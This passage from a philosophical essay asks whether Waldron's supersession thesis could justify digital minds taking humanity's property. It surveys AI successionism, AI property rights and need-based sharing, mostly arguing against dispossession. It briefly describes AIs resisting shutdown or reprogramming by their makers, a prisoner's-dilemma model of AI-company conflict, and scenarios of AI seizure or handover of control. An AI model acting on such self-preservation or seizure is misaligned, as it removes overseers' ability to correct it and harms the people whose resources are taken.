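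The difficulty is that until anyone can reach those resources, digital minds would be competing with people for power stations and land on earth. Giving them 99.99 per cent would then mean taking almost everything from people.

The 2023 paper also suggests some minimum levels for the human share, each with a weaker case than the one before: everyone should have at least a fantastically good life; everyone should have a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe (0.0008 per cent in total for 8 billion people); and existing humanity should control a significant fraction, for example 10 per cent. Ten per cent is a thousand times the human share in policy C. A utilitarian would have to give up about a tenth of everything to grant it, which is no longer a negligible concession.

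### Why people might keep their property

Shulman and Bostrom think that preserving human property rights could be defensible as a practical compromise, even if the best moral theory would not recommend it. It would allow for moral uncertainty and reduce conflict. They compare humans to other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Most people think it is acceptable to keep protecting these groups even when the money would do more good elsewhere.

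The comparison supports keeping humans alive and well, but it gives less support to letting them own property. People protect white rhinos even though the rhinos own nothing. A government of digital minds could likewise treat humans as a protected species, with generous rations and no land of their own. A better reason to let humans keep property is that owners do not have to rely on each new government's goodwill.

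Another part of the case is that digital minds might agree to the arrangement, because their designers could build them to support it. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's values before birth, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences in the case of digital minds. Programmers have to give a digital mind some set of preferences, since there may be no natural default to leave alone, and a well-designed mind might have no hidden wishes that the engineered preferences would frustrate. But in 2023 they also warned that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard. Such consent might prevent conflict, but it is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

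Human property would also have to survive for a long time by digital standards. The 2023 paper points out that wars, revolutions and expropriations might happen at the pace of digital life. If everything happened a thousand times faster, a society that had one expropriation a century would have one about every five weeks. To keep their property, human owners would need institutions far more stable than any that exist now.

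### Stepping aside for a successor

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should engineer its own extinction once it can create artificial beings that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.

Shiller begins with a principle many people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves a little when doing so would harm future generations far more. This applies even when our choice changes who will be born, as climate policy probably does. He argues that it is hard to accept this principle and deny that we should greatly improve future lives when we would have to give up comparatively little. Land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial children could have better lives with less of each. He concludes that people should have artificial children instead of human ones.

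Shiller rejects forcing this on anyone and does not say that people who want children should be barred from having them. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and its resources would pass to its artificial successors as the owners died. This would involve no new taking, because the owners would choose who comes after them.

One could reply that medicine might perfect humans instead, but Shiller thinks that starting from scratch will be easier and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. For those who value diversity, he suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities. The weakest part of his argument is the claim that humans would sacrifice little. He says the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company, but for many people, never having human grandchildren would be a very large sacrifice. Shiller accepts that readers may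 treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

Journalists now call people with similar views AI successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, which Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks whether humans should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, who used to believe something similar, interprets Faggella as saying that humans have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, is an interview with the British cosmologist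 titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

Wealthier people have also said similar things. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Émile Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of humans.

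Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, explained his reasons at more length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He thinks succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable because nobody has the authority to stop it on behalf of all humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power.

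The last step is a prediction, and a strong party can gain resources without having any right to them. Sutton adds a moral point, warning people against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first". But he also says that change should be voluntary and not imposed, which would mean that people who decline to give anything up may keep what they have. Faggella's torch does not change this. AI's potential to spread consciousness further might be a reason to build it and even to support it, but showing that anyone may take a person's house for that purpose would require another argument.

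### Disagreements about succession

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, answers that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to speak for the universe. But a conscious digital mind would also be valuable to itself, so Samuel's point seems to support sharing the world at least as much as keeping it for humans.

Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label obscures a larger group, who reject replacement by AI but want "posthumans" to take over, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves. The difference matters for property because a man who uploads his mind to a computer could presumably keep his house. His neighbour who stays biological gains nothing from that, and could end up sharing the town with people who think thousands of times faster.

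Others would accept successors only on certain conditions. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed preparing artificial successors as insurance in case a catastrophe kills everyone. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much, since few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if they achieved a lot in that time. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* looks for successors that are conscious, are distinct individuals, and have things like art and curiosity. The insurance proposal is the least threatening to people who hold resources now, because they would already be dead when the successors took over.

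Much of the argument in late 2026 is about control rather than property. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes that many people in San Francisco see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Both writers are critics of the idea. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports it. In principle, people could hand over control and keep their homes, but whoever makes the laws can also change who owns the homes.

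### A theory of welfare that keeps humans

People who care only about well-being may seem to have no way of resisting the replacement of humans by super-beneficiaries. If one person in a world of 100 happy humans is replaced by ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being, both total and average well-being rise. After 99 more such replacements, no humans are left. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, so each unit of a human's well-being counts for more, but ten much better lives still add more than the one they replace.

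Group prioritarianism, a theory designed partly for this problem, applies the extra weight to groups, so the more total well-being a group already has, the less any further gain to it counts. Suppose humans get a share *x* of all resources, digital minds get the remaining share *y*, and digital minds produce *k* times as much well-being per unit. If a group's contribution is the square root of its total well-being, the best split maximises √*x* + √(*ky*), which gives humans a share of 1/(*k* + 1).

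With a ratio of 120 to 1, the human share is about 0.8 per cent. With a ratio of 10,000 to 1, it is about 0.01 per cent, as in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. But if the contribution is the logarithm instead of the square root, humans should get half, however efficient the digital minds are. The theory does not determine which curve is correct, so it can support almost any human share above zero. It also depends on treating humans and digital minds as two groups. If every individual counts as a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism again, under which the humans disappear.

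### Property rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AIs with human-level abilities should be able to hold property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. The proposal does not ask humans to hand anything over. Nor does it depend on whether AIs are conscious, because its purpose is to protect people.

Today an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

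A made-up example shows how trade could help. Each side gets 3 if both leave the other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now suppose the two sides can trade, and each gains 2 a year for ten years as long as there is peace. Lasting peace is then worth 23 to each side, compared with 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, because 1 beats 0. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace if they trust each other, but it cannot create all of that trust.

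Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be shut down, by itself, would do less to prevent conflict than a right to make contracts. A right not to be shut down is roughly zero-sum, since the AI's owner loses whatever the AI gains, and humans could not credibly promise to respect it forever. A contract makes both sides better off. For example, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it likes.

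Under this scheme, an AI can acquire a person's land only if the person sells it, and an AI that took the land would break the same law that protects its own property. Over time, AIs could still come to own most of the world through voluntary sales, especially if people had to sell their land to buy food.

That depends partly on what human work is worth. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to trade even if AIs became better at every job. An AI that earns £1,000 an hour designing drugs loses money if it stops to do an hour's cleaning, so it may pay a person to clean instead. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. Both sides can gain from the deal, but the wage may still be too low for the person to live on.

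If digital minds are cheap to copy, there may soon be many whose best available work is cleaning. Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages could then fall towards the cost of running a machine. In the earlier example, a digital mind lives on £100 a year, which no human could do. People who owned land, shares or computer hardware could live on the income, so secure property would matter even more to humans than it does now.

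## Whether supersession can be turned against humanity's holdings

Nobody appears to have published an argument that applies Waldron's thesis to humanity and AI. Waldron writes about land and water, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss the claims of digital minds without citing him. But his premise that just holdings depend on circumstances is general enough to fit their subject, and the argument someone might build from it is easy to reconstruct:

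1. What anyone may justly hold depends on circumstances such as scarcity, population and need.
2. The arrival of digital minds with strong claims to resources would change those circumstances.
3. Humanity's title to what it holds would therefore lapse.
4. Digital minds could then take what humans hold.

### How much of the argument is Waldron's

Waldron supplies the premise about circumstances and part of the premise about digital minds. He says in a footnote that he borrows the phrase "circumstances of justice" loosely from the American philosopher John Rawls, and uses it to include the extent and nature of the claims on available resources. A billion new claimants would change those. But the claimants in his examples are all human, so the argument needs a separate reason to think that digital minds can have claims.

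Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. These two principles would cover an exact computer emulation of a human brain. They settle less about other digital minds, some of which might differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

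*Artificial Persons* (2026) raises a different doubt, arguing that Rawls's conditions for justice may not hold for artificial persons. Rawls thought that principles of justice apply where cooperation is both possible and necessary, because people depend on one another and resources are moderately scarce. Artificial persons' data centres need power from the same supply as everyone else, but that may not create the mutual dependence Rawls assumed. The paper also points out that an artificial person need not have any inner life. If it has none, switching it off may harm nobody, and electricity would not matter to it as water matters to a thirsty person.

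The doubt about dependence is less of a problem for Waldron than for Rawls, because in Waldron's example the Gs must let the thirsty Fs drink even though the Fs have nothing the Gs need. The doubt matters more to contractarians, who think of justice as a bargain. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories of this kind might entitle humans to a large share as long as humans are much more powerful than digital minds. Humans would be unwise to rely on such a theory, because it would entitle them to very little once digital minds became stronger than them.

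The claim that humanity's title would lapse goes well beyond Waldron. In his drought example, the Gs lose the right to keep others out but go on drinking. Humanity also has no single title that could lapse, since particular people, companies and states own particular things. A change that weakens a company's right to an idle power station need not affect a family's right to its vegetable garden. Anyone making the argument would have to make it for each holding separately, and for many holdings it would fail immediately.

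Humans also do not hold everything that digital minds might want. Nobody owns most of the sun's output, so digital minds that collected it in space would take nothing from a present holder. Future humans might have had that energy if digital minds had never existed, and could complain that the division was unfair. Their position would resemble what Truccone-Borgogno calls a supersession-like effect, in which a right that people might have had never comes into existence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early to design institutions for the rights of digital beings and for property claims in space. Agreeing on these claims before anyone can use the resources would avoid some later disputes about taking.

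Waldron's view does not support the conclusion that digital minds may take what humans hold. He does not regard the prospect that a seizure will later look just as a reason to allow it now.

### The charge of inversion

A defender of Waldron could object that if digital minds used his thesis to clear humans off the earth, they would be removing the kind of people it usually protects. In New Zealand, supersession leaves land with people who have nowhere else to go. Humanity is in that position even more clearly than the settlers' descendants, because eight billion people cannot move to another planet. Digital minds can run wherever there is hardware and power, including places where no human could breathe.

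Digital minds also never owned the earth, and supersession, in Waldron's main sense, ends a claim to get something back. This holds even if humanity's holdings had an unjust origin. Humans have driven other animals off much of the best land, and many peoples live on territory that their ancestors took from someone else. Waldron remarks that we are all the descendants of settlers. But the victims were animals and other humans, so digital minds cannot reclaim what they lost. If the old injustices have been superseded, it is because living people need the land and have built their lives on it, which is a reason to leave it with them.

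Digital minds could have a historical claim of their own in one kind of case. Suppose a company makes conscious minds work for years, keeps everything they earn and deletes those that complain. The survivors might claim some of the company's wealth. Supersession could only weaken their claim to particular assets, and Harrison would add that their claim to reparation survives changes in circumstances. But their claim would be against the company, and perhaps against people who knowingly profited, and would not extend to everyone's home.

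So the charge of inversion succeeds against anyone who says Waldron's conclusion licenses a taking by successors, but it is weaker against an argument that relies only on his premise. No former owner had a claim against the honest Gs either, yet the drought still reduced their rights. Someone arguing for digital minds can therefore argue from need alone, without appealing to lapsed injustice, as Truccone-Borgogno does when he extends the word "supersession" to rights that nobody has violated. But the argument then works only for minds that are in need.

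Some digital minds might also have nowhere else to go. If a server's owner is about to switch it off and no other data centre will accept the minds on it, being able in principle to run anywhere does not help them. Waldron makes a similar point about Britain, which has been quick to abolish Commonwealth citizens' rights to settle there whenever large numbers looked likely to use them.

Digital minds could try to meet the objection by building comfortable habitats in orbit and asking all humans to move there. Removal would then no longer mean death, but it does not follow that humans would have to leave. In Waldron's colonial cases, having nowhere else to go matters because it lets people stay on land their ancestors had no right to take. People who came by their land honestly do not normally need that excuse. In a year of plenty, the Gs may stay at their waterhole even if there is a better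 one in the west. People's attachment to their homes is a further reason not to move them.

### After a successful taking

The thesis could do humans more harm after a taking than before one. Suppose digital minds wrongfully seize a region's farms and power stations and cover the land with data centres. Some years later, billions of minds that had no part in the seizure depend on those data centres. If those minds could not survive anywhere else, Waldron's reasoning would tend to protect them, and the human owners might lose their claim to get the land back. The thesis would apply just as it does in New Zealand, with humans in the position of Ngāi Tahu.

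Digital minds running at a thousand times human speed would go through 75 years of experience in about four weeks. If settlers gain a stronger claim by living somewhere for three generations, digital minds could gain one the same way before a court had scheduled the first hearing.

They would probably gain little by it, for two reasons. First, Waldron's argument about attachment also requires the former owners' attachment to fade, and a farmer's attachment would hardly fade in a month. Second, software is much easier to move than human settlers. If the minds could run equally well in another data centre, they would not depend on this one, and those who seized the land could build or rent another. The case for letting them stay would be strong only if spare hardware or power were very scarce.

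Waldron's demand that people reverse a recent injustice at once would therefore be especially important, but it might be impossible to meet, since humans who have just lost their power stations may be unable to reverse anything. The thesis concerns what people ought to do and provides no way to enforce those obligations against a stronger party.

### Digital minds in real need

The best case for digital minds starts from Waldron's general view of justice. He thinks it should focus on the needs and deserts of "whoever happens to be in a given territory", regardless of how they or their ancestors got there. What people have done or earned can still affect their shares, but present people and present resources come first.

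He also gives a more formal reason for ignoring how people arrived. If a principle gives everyone in a certain condition a right to a certain thing, then anyone in that condition has the right, even if a wrong put them there, unless the principle itself makes an exception. Suppose the principle is that a being who will die without a resource may share it. A digital mind that will die without the resource then has a claim to share it, even if a company made the mind recently.

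People who have benefited from the supersession thesis would find it hard to reject its use against their own holdings. A New Zealander who says that present need outweighs Ngāi Tahu's old title cannot consistently say that her own title is safe from the needs of newcomers just because they are AIs. She could still deny that they are conscious or that they need what she has, but she would have to argue for either claim.

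Such need could arise through ordinary business practice. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase older minds and run newer, more productive ones on the same hardware. Huge numbers of psychologically mature minds might then die very young, although they could have lived much longer. If that is a serious loss, or unfair when others live out long lives, these minds could have an especially strong claim to the resources that would keep them running.

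Suppose a town of 10,000 people owns a hydroelectric station that produces 20 megawatts. The town needs 8 megawatts for heating, clean water, its hospital and other essentials, and uses the rest for comfort and business. Nearby, 100,000 digital minds run on 50 watts each, or 5 megawatts in total. Their own power source fails permanently, and nobody else can supply them.

If the minds matter morally as much as people do, the town has to share its power. It can spare 5 megawatts and still have 15. Sharing becomes a problem when there are more minds.

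| Digital minds | Power they need at full speed | What the town would have left | Their speed if the town keeps 8 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 megawatts | 15 megawatts | Full |
| 240,000 | 12 megawatts | 8 megawatts | Full |
| 400,000 | 20 megawatts | Nothing | 60% |
| 1,200,000 | 60 megawatts | Nothing, and the minds are still short | 20% |

With 240,000 minds, the townspeople have lost everything beyond their basic needs, although they have wronged nobody. The argument from need seems to require this large sacrifice if no other help is available, so humans who accept Waldron's premise cannot assume that they will only ever have to give up a little.

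With 400,000 minds, the station can no longer meet the town's basic needs and also run every mind at full speed. If the minds were people, the station could not keep everyone alive, and Waldron's reasoning would not resolve the case. But a digital mind, unlike a human body, can run more slowly. Since doubling a mind's speed takes nearly twice as much hardware, running it at 60 per cent speed should save roughly 40 per cent of the power. All 400,000 minds could then live on 12 megawatts, though they would have fewer thoughts per day.

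The minds could also take turns. If an operator saves a digital mind and restarts it a year later, the mind may lose nothing except a year of other people's company. Its need for electricity is then less urgent than thirst, provided someone reliable has promised to restart it. A saved mind that nobody ever runs again has in effect died. It is therefore fair to ask digital minds to pause until new power arrives, much as the Gs might ask the Fs to ration water until it rains, but pausing cannot be used to dispose of their claims permanently.

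Favouring the town in these ways need not be prejudice against software. If some humans could safely hibernate through a shortage, it would be reasonable to ask them to do so before letting others die.

The argument from need also fails when the minds have enough. If their own power source still works, and they want the town's 20 megawatts to think faster or make happy copies of themselves, they are in the same position as the Fs who wanted more water for their crops. The town could tell them to use their own power, even if they might gain far more from the 20 megawatts than the town does.

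### When someone has made the needy

The weather made the Fs thirsty, but digital minds need power because someone chose to make them, knowing they would need it.

Suppose a company made the 100,000 minds, used them to win customers and then went bankrupt. It should have provided for them, just as parents should support their children before the neighbours have to. Their support should come first from whatever assets the company has left. If those run out, the minds still need electricity and are no more to blame for their situation than the raiders' infants were, so the town has to share. The town can try to recover the cost from the people who took money out of the company.

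If the town invited the company in and prospered from its taxes, the minds have a stronger claim on the town than the Fs had on the Gs, because the town helped to create their need. The waterhole story leaves out this kind of responsibility, which counts in favour of digital minds but not equally against all humans. A herder in northern Kenya did not design, license or profit from these minds, and it would be odd to hold her responsible because she belongs to the same species as those who did.

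Suppose that the 100,000 minds make 300,000 copies of themselves one evening because a larger population can claim more power. The raiders' infants plainly had no part in the raid, but it is harder to say whether a copy had any part in the copying, since it remembers making the plan and probably still approves of it. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the original one. A new person has done nothing wrong, because it did not exist when the decision was made, but another instance of the original person shares the blame.

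On Waldron's view the copies' need counts whether or not they are to blame for it, since he thinks the Gs must share even with the raiders. But blame can still affect who should give something up first. All 400,000 minds could run at a quarter of full speed on the 5 megawatts that the original minds already had. That seems fair to ask of beings who remember choosing to multiply, and it takes nothing more from the town. If the minds had instead designed 300,000 quite different beings who had no memory of the plan, it would be less fair to ask this of them. Those beings would have a better claim to a share of the other 7 megawatts that the town could do without, and their makers could reasonably run slower to support them.

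So the innocence of the needy changes the answer mostly by changing who bears the burden. It cannot show that innocent minds should own what they need, or that the townspeople should go without their own essentials.

The moral hazard is much worse here than in any dispute between humans, because copying software might take minutes, while raising a generation of settlers takes decades. If each new mind had a claim on whatever others could spare, anyone able to make minds could reduce everyone else to subsistence without using force. It would be wrong to respond by letting the new minds die, for the reason Waldron gives against sacrificing the innocent for deterrence.

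It is better to act before anyone makes the minds. Waldron thinks that everyone has a natural duty to help establish just institutions and not to obstruct efforts to settle conflicts justly. Deliberately creating beings that others will have to support seems to violate this duty. Requiring creators to post a bond, an idea from Shulman and Bostrom, would help enforce it. If a digital mind costs £100 a year to run, a deposit of £5,000 earning 2 per cent after inflation would support it indefinitely. Making a million minds would then require £5 billion up front. The bond would not punish any mind for existing, since its running costs would already be covered.

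A bond works only where a government can enforce it. Someone could make the minds secretly, or in a country with no such rule, and reveal them only once they existed. The people asked to share could reasonably demand that the copying stop as a condition of helping, but the existing minds would still need power.

### What transfer and displacement would require

Even a duty to share requires more than the premise that circumstances matter. The digital minds must have interests that count, need the resource to survive, and have no other way of getting it, and sharing must leave humans with enough. If these conditions hold, humans have a duty to give the digital minds access to the resource, but not to transfer ownership of it.

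A compulsory transfer with compensation would require the further premise that a large enough benefit to others can justify taking something whose owner will not sell. Many people accept this when a government needs a strip of land for a railway. It might equally justify making a company sell a piece of empty desert for a data centre that would keep many minds alive. Somebody impartial would have to judge whether the benefit was large enough, and a parliament in which digital minds held 99 per cent of the votes might not be impartial about everyone else's property.

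Payment also falls short when people need what they lost and cannot buy a replacement. A farmer forced to sell to a railway for a hundred times the value of her farm can buy another. If digital minds compel every farmer to sell, no farm is left to buy, however rich the farmers are. Compensation at that scale would have to include somewhere for people to live and food for them to eat. Without those, taking everything would displace people, even if every human received a fortune.

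Justifying displacement without compensation requires a much stronger premise, such as simple utilitarianism, which sets no limit on what a holder may lose for the sake of greater total well-being. But a simple utilitarian does not need Waldron's thesis, because the minds' greater efficiency would justify the displacement even if humanity's title had never weakened and nobody was in need.

Higher moral status might also justify taking what humans hold. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers beings with capacities that humans cannot conceive of, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency. Such capacities might give them a higher kind of moral standing. If a resource could keep only humans or only these beings alive, that standing might decide who should get it, a question Waldron's reasoning doesn't answer. But it would not justify taking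 humans' resources when these beings already had enough, unless it also removed their duty to respect what lesser beings have.

Humans have often acted as though their own standing removed that duty towards animals, so they can't dismiss the idea without argument. But Shulman and Bostrom say our present treatment of animals is full of horrific abuses, and they warn against using it as a template for how we treat digital minds. It would be no better as a template for how digital minds should treat humans. Also, if humans cannot conceive of the special capacities, they have to take the word of those who claim to have them, and the claimants would gain the earth if believed.

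Someone might argue instead that humans could forfeit their holdings by mistreating digital minds. This could justify making the people responsible pay, perhaps heavily. But it would justify dispossessing everyone only if guilt passed to people who took no part, including children. Waldron's treatment of the raiders' infants gives a strong reason to reject that premise. Digital minds have as much interest in rejecting it as humans do, since some of them may be copies or descendants of wrongdoers.

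Digital minds would also have reason to be wary of the other premises. If greater efficiency or higher standing entitles a newcomer to displace a holder, it does so whether the holder is human or digital. Newer models would probably keep appearing, and a digital mind that took a human's resources on either ground would have to give them up once a model that ranked higher on that ground claimed them.
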